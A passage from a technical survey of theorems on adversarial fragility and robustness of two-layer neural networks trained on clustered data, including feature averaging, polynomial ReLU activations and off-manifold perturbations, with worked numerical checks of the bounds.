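f(x) = (1/d) Σ_i y_i μ_i·x.

f equals 1 or −1 at every cluster mean, with the correct sign. Its weight vector has length √(k/d) ≈ 0.32, so a step of length √(d/k) ≈ 3.2 along this vector, toward the opposite sign, brings the output to zero, and any longer step flips its sign. The step moves the point a distance of 1 along each of the ten mean directions. Each of these moves changes the output by 0.1, for a total change of 1.

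The cluster means are 14.1 apart, so a classifier that assigned each point to the nearest mean would withstand any perturbation shorter than 7.1. After the step of 3.2, the point still clearly belongs to its original cluster, since it is 3.2 from its own mean and 13.0 from the nearest mean with the other label. The robust network falls between the nearest-mean classifier and the standard network. Without noise, it keeps the correct label for any perturbation shorter than √d/2 = 5, although its general guarantee is only √d/8 = 1.25.

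The robustness of the linear rule depends strongly on the number of clusters. With one cluster in each class, √(d/k) is 7.1, exactly half the distance between the means, and the linear rule is as robust as possible. Each additional pair of clusters gives the attacker two more directions that each help a little.

### Why a trained ReLU network behaves like the linear rule

A ReLU network could avoid this weakness by giving each cluster its own unit, inactive everywhere else. In the example, the KKT equations rule this out. Take a unit with positive output weight v_j and write c_i for λ_i s_ij, the strength with which mean i contributes to its weights. Since the means are orthogonal, the unit's input at mean l is

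v_j (d y_l c_l + S), where S = Σ_i y_i c_i.

Suppose S were negative. The unit's input would then be negative at every mean labeled −1, so the unit would be inactive there and those means would contribute nothing to its weights. S would then be a sum of non-negative terms, a contradiction. If S were zero and the unit's weights were not all zero, some mean labeled −1 would have to contribute even though the unit would be inactive there, which is also impossible. So S is positive, and the unit is active at all five means labeled +1. Its input cannot be negative at a mean labeled −1 either, because that mean would then contribute nothing and the input would equal v_j S, which is positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the units with negative output weights.

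Every unit that has any effect is therefore active, or exactly at its activation boundary, at all ten means. At those points the ReLU changes nothing, and the network's output is a plain sum over its units:

N(x) = Σ_i y_i A_i (μ_i·x + 1), where A_i = Σ_j v_j² λ_i s_ij.

Vardi and colleagues prove that under their condition, which allows up to 33 orthogonal points at d = 100, the network outputs exactly 1 or −1 on every training point. This gives ten equations for the ten numbers A_i. Because the classes are balanced, the only solution is A_i = 1/d for every i, which makes the formula the linear rule f.

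The argument also requires the network to stay linear during the attack. Starting from a mean labeled +1, the step raises the input of every negative unit, so these units stay active. It lowers the input of every positive unit, but the equations imply that this input falls by less than 60% before the output reaches zero, so the positive units stay active too. In this example, a step of 3.2 therefore brings the output of every KKT network to zero, as it does for the linear rule. This holds at any width, because adding units only divides the same ten contributions among more of them.

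Noise and imperfect orthogonality make the general proof harder, but Frei and colleagues follow the same idea. For each cluster, they sum λ_i v_j² s_ij over its training points and over the units whose output weight has the sign of the cluster's label. This sum lies between about 0.29/d and 1.31/d, so every cluster has a comparable influence on the network. At a typical test point, the network's output is at most 2 in absolute value. The units that favour the wrong label may be inactive there, but their inputs are only a limited amount below zero. The first part of z raises those inputs to zero, and the second part increases the units' outputs until the network's output changes sign. The proof does not follow the path of training at any stage.

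### The sizes at which the theorem applies

Without noise and with orthogonal means, the assumption of Frei and colleagues reduces to k ≤ (d + 1)/10, and the example of ten clusters in 100 dimensions just meets it. Adding a little noise, with σ = 1/√d, makes the allowance Δ equal to 4 ln d, or 18.4 at d = 100. The left side of the assumption is then 19.4k and the right side is 8.3, so it fails even for one cluster. Two clusters first satisfy it at about d = 550.

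At d = 10,000, each cluster adds 37.8 to the left side and the right side is 996, which allows up to 26 clusters if their means are orthogonal. If the means are placed at random, their inner products are typically about 100 in magnitude, and the limit is usually about four clusters. With σ = 1, even two orthogonal clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions.

The conditions on the number of training points also conflict at d = 100, because one requires at least 21 points per cluster and another allows at most 13 points in total.

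The theorem can be uninformative even when its assumptions hold, because "of order √(d/(c²k))" omits a constant. The proof by Frei and colleagues gives an explicit formula for the perturbation z. For d = 10,000, 26 orthogonal clusters, σ = 1/√d and equal classes, the formula gives a length of about 450. The means are only 141 apart, so a perturbation that long could carry a point well past another cluster, and the theorem doesn't show that the network is fragile with these values. The linear rule suggests a much smaller value, √(d/k) ≈ 20. For the explicit formula to give less than half the distance between two means, k has to be roughly 1,000, and the assumption then requires d to be nearly 600,000.

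The theorem therefore describes how fragility grows as d and k increase together, but it can't predict the attack size for a particular network of moderate dimension. Its constants seem very loose, since the exact calculation gives 3.2 at d = 100 and Vardi and colleagues found short universal perturbations in experiments at similar dimensions. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for many more clusters than they assume, including arrangements that no linear classifier can separate.

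### The limit of infinite training time

The theorem is asymptotic in time as well, because training reaches the direction of a KKT point only in the limit. After a finite time, it has passed through points that approximately meet the KKT conditions. Lyu and Li show that for a two-layer network the loss falls roughly as 1/(t ln t) and the length of the weights grows only as √(ln t). Vardi and colleagues trained to a loss below 10^−30, well past the point where practical training stops. This would take on the order of 10^28 units of training time at a constant learning rate, but they raised the rate by 10% every 100 iterations.

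*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies how slowly training approaches its limit in a network of two ReLU units with fixed output weights, trained on the points −1 and 1 with opposite labels. With one point per class, the limit is the most robust solution, with the boundary at zero. The paper proves that under ordinary gradient descent, for almost every starting point, the distance between the boundary and zero shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the remaining distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. Clustered data may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a trained network has reached its limit.

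It is also unclear whether stopping early makes a network more or less fragile. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST and found that longer training noticeably increased the l2 distance from both training and test images to the decision boundary. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which compare the final network with the most robust one that could fit the same data. A network can become more robust throughout training and still end far from that optimum.

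Finally, the KKT result depends on the training method and the architecture. Lyu and Li's proof for ReLU networks covers gradient flow, while their proof for gradient descent with finite steps requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. The result also requires a homogeneous network, and deep networks with bias terms generally are not homogeneous. The theorems also assume, rather than prove, that gradient flow reaches a loss below 1/n.

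## Proofs that other training choices give robust networks on the same clusters

The fragility theorems concern two-layer ReLU networks whose training labels give only the class. Later papers changed either the labels or the activation function and proved that training without adversarial examples then finds a robust network on very similar data. In these proofs the data again fill their space, so D = d. Some of the papers scale the cluster means to length 1, but all lengths below assume means of length √d.

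### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, tracked gradient descent step by step on k clusters with exactly orthogonal means. The noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. The network's output weights are all the same size, half positive and half negative. Training changes only the first layer, which starts from very small random weights.

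They proved that the weights of every positive unit approach the same multiple of the sum of the means labeled +1. The negative units do the same with the means labeled −1, and all biases stay small. They call this feature averaging. Up to a positive factor, the network becomes

f(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μ_j·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μ_j·x),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the clusters of each class. At a mean labeled +1, the first term is d and the second is zero. The universal perturbation of the previous section lowers the first term and raises the second, and they become equal when its length reaches √(d/k). This is the same length as for the linear rule, 3.2 for ten clusters in 100 dimensions.

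The averaging comes from how the units' weights grow. Each training step adds to a unit's weights a multiple of every training point that activates the unit, and the multiple depends on how sensitive the loss is to the network's output at that point. Li and colleagues show that after the first step, every positive unit is active at every training point labeled +1. They also show that the network's outputs at all training points stay almost equal in size, which makes the loss almost equally sensitive to each output. Since the clusters contain similar numbers of points, their means enter the weights in nearly equal amounts, and training does not separate clusters within a class.

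Unlike the KKT theorems, this result applies after a finite number of steps, but it requires small starting weights, a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, and at least order k⁷ training points, where k is the number of clusters. If the constants in these bounds were 1, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million training points.

In simulations, averaging appeared at far smaller sizes. With k = 10, d = 3,072, ten units and 1,000 training points, each unit had nearly equal cosines with all five means of its class, and using 50,000 points did not change this. Li and colleagues say that averaging depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights. Networks that start from larger weights may still be fragile, since the KKT theorems hold for any starting weights.

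### Training on cluster labels

Li and colleagues then trained a network to predict the cluster instead of the class. It has one output per cluster, and the softmax function turns the k outputs into probabilities. To recover the class, the classifier adds the probabilities of the clusters labeled +1 and subtracts those of the clusters labeled −1. They proved that under gradient descent, the units feeding each output align with the mean of that output's cluster, and that the classifier withstands every perturbation of length up to √d/10 on almost all points.

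This guarantee exceeds √(d/k) only when there are more than 100 clusters, but the bound is loose. Once the weights are large, the softmax lets the largest output determine the classification, and that output belongs to the nearest mean. Without noise, such a classifier withstands any perturbation shorter than √(d/2), which is half the distance between two means.

Cluster labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues describe a network in which the weights of the unit for cluster j are μ_j plus the sum of all the means in the same class. This network identifies every cluster correctly, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted class. Gradient descent happens not to produce this network.

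In the simulation with d = 3,072, the network trained on cluster labels was more robust than the one trained on class labels. However, Li and colleagues computed the class in this test by summing the raw outputs rather than the softmax probabilities, so they tested a less robust classifier than the one in the theorem. An attacker can raise all five raw outputs of the wrong class slightly, and the small increases add up. With perfectly aligned units and no noise, a perturbation of length √(d/6) ≈ 23 is enough to change the predicted class, compared with √(d/2) ≈ 39 for the nearest-mean rule and √(d/10) ≈ 18 for feature averaging.

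Adversarial training on the same data, with ten times as many units, also made the network much more robust than standard training did, though slightly less robust than training with cluster labels. It worked best with attacks of length 40, close to half the distance between the means. The units became partly specialised in single clusters.

### A polynomial activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the class labels and changed the activation function. Their network has no biases and computes

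f_p(x) = Σ_j v_j · max(0, w_j·x)^p / |w_j|^(p−1).

The activation function is a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, a unit's output is the ReLU output times c^(p−1), where c is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. The average of five orthogonal means has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them, so at p = 3 a unit aligned with the average produces only a fifth of its ReLU output for each of these means.

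The power p has two effects, one on the robustness of a network with a unit for each cluster and the other on whether training finds such a network. For the first, suppose that every unit is aligned with one cluster mean and all clusters have equal weight. Starting from a mean labeled +1, the attacker moves a fraction a of the way back along this mean and a fraction b_l along each mean l labeled −1. The network's output is then proportional to

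(1 − a)^p − Σ_l b_l^p,

and the squared length of the perturbation is d(a² + Σ_l b_l²). At p = 1, the attacker gains by spreading the perturbation over many means, because many small fractions have a large sum compared with the sum of their squares. At p = 2 the output depends on the same sum of squares as the length, so spreading brings no advantage, and for p > 2 it makes the attack weaker. The shortest successful perturbation has length √(d/2) for every p of at least 2. Min and Vidal prove that this classifier also withstands nearly that length when the data are noisy, provided the noise is small or the dimension is large.

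The second effect occurs early in training. If the starting weights are very small, the units first turn towards certain directions while their weights remain small, and only later grow. Min and Vidal derive an equation for this turning phase, with the cluster means themselves as the training set. Take a positive unit and let c_i and c_j be its cosines with two means labeled +1, both positive. Their equation implies

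d/dt ln(c_i/c_j) = p (c_i^(p−2) − c_j^(p−2)).

Suppose the cosines are 0.2 and 0.1. At p = 1 the right-hand side is 5 − 10 = −5, so the ratio of the cosines falls towards 1 and the unit turns towards an average of the means. At p = 2 the ratio does not change. At p = 3 the right-hand side is 3 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.3, so the ratio grows and the unit turns towards the mean that was already closer. If p is very large, the outputs and gradients are almost zero for most inputs, and training stalls.

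This explains the direction in which the units turn, but in 2024 Min and Vidal could only conjecture where training would end. Li and colleagues later proved the conjecture for the ordinary ReLU with fixed output weights. Min and Vidal's simulations supported both parts of the conjecture. They used ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and a network with 2,000 units and starting weights of about 10⁻⁷. At p = 1, the units with large weights aligned with the two class averages, and at p = 3 they aligned with the ten individual cluster means.

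They also trained networks of 500 units to tell whether an MNIST digit is odd or even, so that each digit is a hidden cluster within its class. Robust accuracy rose with p, as it did when the networks were trained to identify the digit, a task without hidden clusters of this kind. The accuracies below are averages over five MNIST training runs.

| Attack on MNIST networks | p = 1 (ReLU) | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
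|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| l-infinity, size 0.05 | 51.2% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| l-infinity, size 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| l2, size 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| l2, size 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

The gains are large, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but they do not confirm that alignment is the cause. Min and Vidal used ordinary rather than very small starting weights, and the units did not come to represent single digits. In most rows, the largest gain is between p = 1 and p = 2, although according to the equation above, units should not turn towards single means at p = 2. The first effect of the power may therefore matter more here than the second. Min and Vidal suggest another cause, which is that the hidden units' responses to different images varied in more directions with larger p.

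A further experiment used Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes, with the classes merged into ten arbitrary groups. ResNet152, a large network already trained on other photographs, converted each image into a list of features, and only the small pReLU network on top was trained on the groups. Again, a larger p gave higher accuracy and more robustness.

### The largest perturbation any classifier can withstand

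Min and Vidal (2025) show in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (a GMM is a Gaussian mixture model) that the radius √(d/2) is the best possible for orthogonal clusters. Suppose two clusters from opposite classes have means μ₁ and μ₂, and every point moves half the distance between the means, towards the other cluster. The points μ₁ + ξ and μ₂ + ξ then both arrive at (μ₁ + μ₂)/2 + ξ, where any classifier gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Each point has moved exactly √(d/2). With five clusters in each class, every cluster can be paired with one from the other class, so every classifier fails on at least half of the points at this attack size.

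The most accurate classifier for clean data, which is given all the means, nearly reaches this limit when d is large or the noise is small. In effect, it chooses the nearest mean.

The main theorem of the 2025 paper is that gradient flow on a pReLU network with p > 2 also comes close to the limit. The guaranteed radius is √(d/2) minus a term of order σ^(2/p)√d, up to logarithmic factors, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, each unit turns towards the cluster mean initially closest to it in angle, and in the second, the weights grow. If s is the sum of the squared weights of the units aligned with one cluster, s approximately follows ds/dt = s(1 − s), so it settles at 1 for every cluster. The clusters therefore end up with equal influence, and the network is close to the robust one described above.

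The theorem assumes squared-error loss, an equal number of training points in every cluster, and starting weights of order σ^(8k), which is 10⁻⁸⁰ for σ = 0.1 and ten clusters if the omitted factors are 1. Each unit must also start clearly closer to one mean of its class than to the others, and every mean must have at least one unit that starts closest to it. Random starting weights in a high-dimensional space do not meet this condition, because their cosines with all the means are close to zero. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still reached the robust solution, but only when those weights were small.

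One experiment used 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, where √(d/k) is 10 and √(d/2) is about 32. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier were all fragile. Only the pReLU network, with p = 3, came close to the best possible robustness. So on these data, adding layers does not remove the fragility, and not every change of activation function does.

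### The time needed to reach a robust solution

Gradient flow theorems do not count the steps of an actual training run. Smorodinsky and colleagues do count them, for the model of two ReLU units and two training points described earlier, whose decision boundary approaches its best position, zero, only in proportion to 1/ln t. Their proof gives the boundary as

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as ln t. If the biases start at zero, as is common, the boundary also starts exactly at zero, and training first moves it away and then slowly brings it back.

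Of 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 learned to classify both points. By the paper's calculation, the numerator tends to a value of at least 1 in about 10% of these successful runs. If it equals 1, the denominator has to reach 100 before the boundary is within 0.01 of zero. Given how fast the weights grow at the simulation's learning rate of 0.05, this would take roughly 10⁴⁴ steps. The same run would need only about 100,000 steps to come within 0.1.

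In this small model, slow convergence therefore loses only the last few per cent of the possible robustness. Feature averaging loses much more when there are many clusters, since it reduces the radius by a factor of √(k/2). The logarithmic rate doesn't carry over directly to the pReLU theorem, because it comes from the exponential loss, under which the weights grow forever. Under the squared-error loss, they settle at a finite size. Nobody has yet proved how many steps of ordinary gradient descent a pReLU network needs on clustered data.

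### Knowledge of the clusters, orthogonality and depth

Training on cluster labels requires knowing which cluster each training example belongs to. This is easy when the classes are groups of known categories, such as odd and even digits, but most image data sets have no labels finer than their classes. The pReLU network needs no cluster labels, but it does need inputs of similar length, because its output scales with the p-th power of the input's length. Min and Vidal therefore centred and normalised their images.

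The proofs for both remedies assume exactly orthogonal means, whereas Frei and colleagues proved fragility for nearly orthogonal ones. So the theorems about robust training cover a narrower class of data than the theorems about fragile training. Li and colleagues tested feature averaging with means that were not quite orthogonal, but the test was very mild. The largest cosine they tried was 0.009, while means placed at random in 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.018.

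Li and colleagues also tested finer labels on deeper networks. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either the usual ten labels or two groups of five classes, and measured how accurately each network separated the two groups under attack. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust on both data sets, under both l2 and l-infinity attacks. This agrees with the theory but does not show that feature averaging caused the difference, since ten labels also give a network more information about each image.

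They looked for averaging more directly in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its final layer with a two-layer ReLU network and retrained only the last layers. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, the new units had similar cosines with the average features of all five classes in their group. With ten labels, the units aligned with single classes. Features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, gave similar results. Averaging can therefore occur in the last layers of a deep network, where the features already form clusters. It is not known whether it also occurs in the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features.

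Another way to avoid the problem is to build the final classifier without gradient descent. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) take features from a pretrained network and estimate each class's mean and covariance from labeled examples, which define an ellipsoid for the class. They assign an input to the class with the nearest ellipsoid, correcting for the ellipsoid's size and the class's frequency. A formula then gives a radius within which the label provably cannot change. For round clusters of equal size and frequency whose means are orthogonal and equally far apart, this radius at a cluster mean is half the distance between two means, again √(d/2).

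This method does not require orthogonal means, and the features only have to follow a Gaussian mixture approximately, though the guarantee weakens gradually as the fit gets worse. The guarantee also depends on the pretrained network. If that network can stretch small changes in the image by a factor of L, the certified radius in the image is L times smaller than in the features. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracy at or near the level of the best existing methods on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. But they fit only one ellipsoid to each class, so a class with several separate clusters would again need cluster labels.

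## Proofs about perturbations that leave the data subspace

The proofs so far use data without a dimension gap, so no perturbation can leave the data subspace. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued that the gap is a key source of adversarial examples, because training can produce a boundary that classifies points correctly on the data manifold but incorrectly close to it. Later work gives three different accounts of how training affects the weights in the g off-manifold directions. Melamed and colleagues show that when the data lie in a linear subspace, gradient descent never changes these weights, so they keep their random initial values. Haldar and colleagues attribute the adversarial vulnerability to weights that the network learns from the cluster shifts. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues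 that gradient descent learns useful weights in directions where the data vary little, but too slowly.

### Weights that gradient descent never changes

Melamed and colleagues study the same kind of two-layer ReLU network as before, with m hidden units but no biases. The starting values in each unit's weight vector w_j are independent normal draws with variance 1/D. The output weights v_j are 1/√m or −1/√m with random signs, and training leaves them alone. For one training point x with label y, the gradient of the logistic loss L with respect to w_j is

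L′(yN(x)) · y · v_j · s_j · x,

where s_j is 1 if unit j is active at x and 0 if it is inactive. Everything in front of x is a single number, so each update adds a multiple of a training point to w_j. All the training points lie in the data subspace, and therefore the part of w_j at right angles to that subspace never changes. The same holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few training points at a time.

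This leftover part has length about √(g/D), or 0.97 at d = 100 and D = 2,000. It doesn't affect accuracy, because its inner product with every point in the subspace is zero. But an attacker can exploit it with a perturbation that leaves the subspace.

At a point x in the subspace, the off-manifold part of the output's gradient is the sum of v_j times the leftover part of w_j, over the units that are active at x. Only the trained parts of the weights determine which units are active, so the leftovers are still independent random vectors. If a of the m units are active, the squared length of the sum is about ag/(mD). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least √(ag/(2mD)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−g/16). With half the units active, d = 100 and D = 2,000, the typical length is 0.69 and the lower bound is 0.49. If the output at x is 1, the decision boundary is about 1.5 away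 from x by a linear approximation, while a cluster mean has length 10.

In the earlier example of a line of data in a plane, the effect of extra dimensions depended on whether the off-manifold coefficient b shrinks as g grows. Here b shrinks, because each coordinate of the off-manifold gradient has typical size √(a/(mD)). As D grows with d fixed, the l2 size of the attack levels off while its l-infinity size keeps falling.

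A large gradient does not guarantee a successful attack, since units can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation. Multiply each unit's leftover part by the sign of its output weight and add up the results. Subtracting a multiple of this sum from x should lower the input of every positive unit and raise the input of every negative one, which pushes the output down. It does so if each unit's inner product with the sum comes mainly from its own leftover part. That part contributes about g/D, and the other units together contribute about √(gm)/D with a random sign, so g has to be well above m. The theorem requires g ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²D). It then gives a perturbation of length at most

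8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/a′) · √(D/g)

that reverses the sign of the output, where a′ is the number of active units whose output weights favour the wrong label. Its direction is the same for every input, up to sign.

The numbers are again far from those used in practice. At d = 100 and D = 2,000, the condition allows at most six hidden units. For an output of 1 and a′ = m/4, the bound on the perturbation's length is 46, while a calculation with typical values and half the units active gives a length of about 2 in the same direction. Melamed and colleagues attribute the width limit to their proof technique. The gradient theorem holds at any width.

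The bound also grows with the network's output. The slope of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the output rises, so training effectively stops once the smallest output on the training set reaches the order of ln²D. For data of length √D, a perturbation of that order is relatively tiny when D is very large. At D = 2,000, however, ln²D (58) is larger than √D (45).

### Smaller starting weights and regularization

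If random starting weights cause the fragility, smaller ones should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-manifold gradient is at most β√(2ag/m), with the same probability as before. Lowering β from the usual 1/√D to 1/(D√2) makes the gradient at most 1/√D. For an output of about 1, the linear approximation then gives an attack size of order √D. At D = 2,000, this change makes the starting weights about 63 times smaller.

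Regularization has the same effect more gradually. Adding the penalty ½λ|w|² to the loss, where w is all the first-layer weights, multiplies the leftover part by 1 − ηλ at every step of size η. No other term of the loss changes it, so T steps multiply it by (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the values used in one of their small experiments, shrinking the leftover part 63-fold would take about 41,000 steps.

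These results bound the gradient only at points in the data subspace. The gradient could be larger away from the subspace, so the results do not prove that the network is robust.

The experiments agree with the proofs. For seven points on a line in a plane, a network with 100 hidden units and ordinary starting weights had a decision boundary close to the points, just off the line. Dividing the starting weights by 3 moved the boundary much further away, and so did regularization. A five-layer network behaved similarly. Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on their 28-dimensional sphere data and on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, and attacked 200 points with PGD. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made off-manifold and unrestricted attacks harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

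The proof requires inputs to be exactly zero in the g off-manifold directions. MNIST only approximates this. Of its 784 principal components (perpendicular directions ranked by variance), the first 86 contain 90% of the variance and the first 153 contain 95%. The images still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so gradient descent changes the weights there. Curved manifolds are also difficult because a direction perpendicular to the data at one point may run along the data at another. Melamed and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

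### Weights learned from the cluster shifts

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights lose their influence in the long run. The trained weights grow without limit while the leftover weights stay the same, so the leftover share of the total tends to zero. The KKT formula for w_j gives the same result, because it makes w_j a weighted sum of training inputs, which lies in the data subspace.

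They concede that the leftover part still matters after finite training, and it can do so for a very long time. In Melamed and colleagues' network, the off-manifold gradient stays bounded while the output eventually grows only in proportion to ln t, where t is the training time. Doubling the distance to the boundary therefore requires squaring the training time.

Their own explanation relies on the cluster shifts. Let q be the cluster of training point i, and let P_off = I − MMᵀ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the off-manifold directions. Since P_off M = 0, the KKT formula splits into

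MMᵀw_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij [M(μ_q + ξ_i) + MMᵀ(ζ_q + ω_i)],

P_off w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij P_off(ζ_q + ω_i).

The signal drops out of the second line, leaving only the contribution of the shifts and the ambient noise. No amount of training removes this contribution.

The attack uses two vectors, one for each part:

u_on = Σ_q y_q (Mμ_q + MMᵀζ_q) and u_off = Σ_q y_q P_off ζ_q.

The perturbation works in the same two stages as in the proof by Frei and colleagues. The main theorem is that, for a typical new point with label y, subtracting y times a suitable multiple of either vector reverses the network's output with high probability. The table gives upper bounds on the size of these perturbations, up to constant factors, where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters.

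| Perturbation | l2 size | l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | d / (cτ√(kg)) | d√(2 ln(2g)) / (cgτ) |
| On-manifold | √(d / (c²k(2 + τ²))) | (√d + τ√(2 ln(2d))) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

One step in the derivation of the l-infinity bounds is wrong for most subspaces because it assumes P_off has d zeros on its diagonal. Replacing g and d with D inside the logarithms fixes the step and changes the bounds only slightly.

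We can evaluate the bounds for ten clusters, five in each class, with d = 100, D = 2,000, and every omitted constant set to 1.

| Bound | τ² = d/D | τ² = 1/D |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold, l2 | 6.5 | 65 |
| Off-manifold, l-infinity | 1.9 | 19 |
| On-manifold, l2 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| On-manifold, l-infinity | 10.5 | 10.1 |

As D grows with d fixed, the off-manifold l2 bounds approach 6.3 and 63. With the smaller shift, the clusters are only about 14 apart, so the bound of 63 is uninformative.

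A larger dimension gap g makes l2 attacks easier only up to a point, although Haldar and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that attacks become easier as the gap grows. The off-manifold l2 bound falls as 1/√g if τ is fixed, but the theory keeps τ² below a small multiple of d/D, so gτ² cannot keep growing with D and the bound levels off. The l-infinity bound tends to zero off the manifold but not on it.

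That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four expressions are upper bounds on the size of the smallest successful perturbation. A constant upper bound does not show that this size stays large. In the example, the on-manifold l-infinity bound is even larger than the l2 bound, although a vector's l-infinity norm never exceeds its l2 norm.

For ten clusters without noise, a more exact comparison is possible. Treat the shifts as orthogonal to one another and to the signal, which is nearly true at D = 2,000. Every training point then has squared length R = d + Dτ², and the earlier argument again shows that the trained network behaves like the linear rule, with R in place of d. Bringing the output to zero takes a perturbation of length

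R / (τ√(kg)) off the manifold, and R / √(kd(1 + τ²)) on it.

With τ² = d/D these lengths are 6.5 and 6.2, and with τ² = 1/D they are 33 and 3.2. The off-manifold attack is shorter only if the off-manifold part of the shift is longer than the on-manifold part of the data point, and the theory rules out shifts that large. So at convergence, the cluster shifts do not make off-manifold attacks the shortest in l2 norm. Haldar and colleagues also note that their on-manifold l2 bound is comparable to the off-manifold one or somewhat smaller.

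If an off-manifold attack on a trained network is much shorter than these figures, weights left over from initialization are a likely cause. However, Haldar and colleagues found in their simulation that weight decay or smaller initial weights made little difference to off-manifold fragility.

### Whether the attack direction is off the manifold

The vector u_off is orthogonal to the signal subspace, but it is a signed sum of the cluster shifts, which carry information about the labels. It therefore lies among the directions that the training data occupy.

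Melamed and colleagues would instead classify an attack along u_off as on-manifold, because their data subspace contains all the data, including the directions that the shifts add. Ten clusters leave 1,890 directions empty. Without ambient noise, the KKT weights are zero in those directions, so an attacker cannot use the mechanism proposed by Haldar and colleagues there. The leftover starting weights of Melamed and colleagues lie only in those empty directions. The two theorems therefore use "off-manifold" for attacks in separate sets of directions.

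One can also see the attack as a variant of the one by Frei and colleagues. If we treat Mμ_q + ζ_q as the mean of cluster q in the larger space, u_off is the off-manifold part of the signed sum of the means. In this view, the network still averages features of the clusters, and some of those features come from the shifts.

The resulting error can still reasonably be called unnatural. With τ² = d/D, the perturbation of length 6.5 leaves the signal unchanged. The point ends up 6.5 from the centre of its own cluster and about 19 from the nearest centre with the other label. If the signal defines the label, the network is wrong, and a nearest-centre classifier would still be right.

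The term "off-manifold" is accurate if the manifold is the flat patch of a single cluster, but misleading if readers take it to mean a direction without data. A simulation could avoid this ambiguity by splitting each perturbation into three parts: one in the signal subspace, one in the k directions that the shifts add, and one in the g − k directions that contain no data. The shifts could not cause any fragility found in the g − k empty directions.

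### The assumptions behind the four bounds

As noted earlier, the near-orthogonality condition requires a d in the millions even for two clusters. In that case Δ′, the allowance for noise and shifts, can be at most d/21. Written out, the allowance is

Δ′ = 2(1 + √2)√d (ln d + z) + z², with z = 1 + τ√(13D/8).

A further assumption sets a minimum for the shifts, so that their off-manifold parts stand out from the ambient noise:

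gτ²/(20k) > (1 + 1/(10k)) · √(13gτ²/8).

Dividing both sides by √(gτ²) and squaring gives gτ² > (13/8)(20k + 2)². The right-hand side is about 2,870 for two clusters and about 66,000 for ten. In the example above, gτ² is at most 95. Longer shifts also increase z, to at least 69 for two clusters, and the condition on Δ′ then requires d to be about 79 million.

The proof of the on-manifold bounds uses a similar condition, with d in place of g and an extra factor greater than 1 on the right, so for two clusters dτ² must also exceed 2,870. But Δ′ includes the term 13Dτ²/8, so keeping Δ′ below d/21 requires Dτ² < d/34, and hence dτ² < d²/(34D). For fixed d, this upper limit tends to zero as D grows, and the two requirements contradict each other once D exceeds about d²/98,000. All the assumptions can hold together only if d is above two billion.

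Haldar and colleagues discuss both kinds of attack as the dimension gap grows without limit. For the on-manifold attack, their assumptions exclude that limit at any fixed d, because they require the on-manifold parts of the shifts to be long. The off-manifold bounds do not need this condition, so they still hold in the limit. The condition is probably an artefact of the proof, because very short on-manifold parts would barely move the cluster means, and the argument of Frei and colleagues should then work without it.

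### Slow learning in directions of low variance

The 2026 paper by Haldar and colleagues replaces the sharp boundary around the data subspace with a difference of degree. Directions in which the data vary a lot are on-manifold, and those in which they vary little are off-manifold. Off-manifold features can still help tell the classes apart, and they become essential when the classes overlap on the manifold.

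A two-feature example shows the mechanism. Let class +1 have a first feature u between −1 and 9 and a second feature s of 0.5. Let class −1 have u between −9 and 1 and s of −0.5. The classes overlap in u, but s separates them perfectly. A linear classifier that uses the sign of u + rs labels every point correctly once r exceeds 2. At r = 2.2, the closest point is only 0.04 from the boundary. At r = 10 the distance is 0.40, and as r grows further it approaches 0.5, the best possible value. The classifier therefore reaches perfect accuracy at a much smaller r than it needs for good robustness. Increasing r means giving s more relative weight, which gradient descent does slowly because the values of s are small.

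If the classes did not overlap in u, with one between 1 and 9 and the other between −9 and −1, the classifier with r = 0 would already keep every point at least 1 from the boundary. Slow learning of s would then do little harm.

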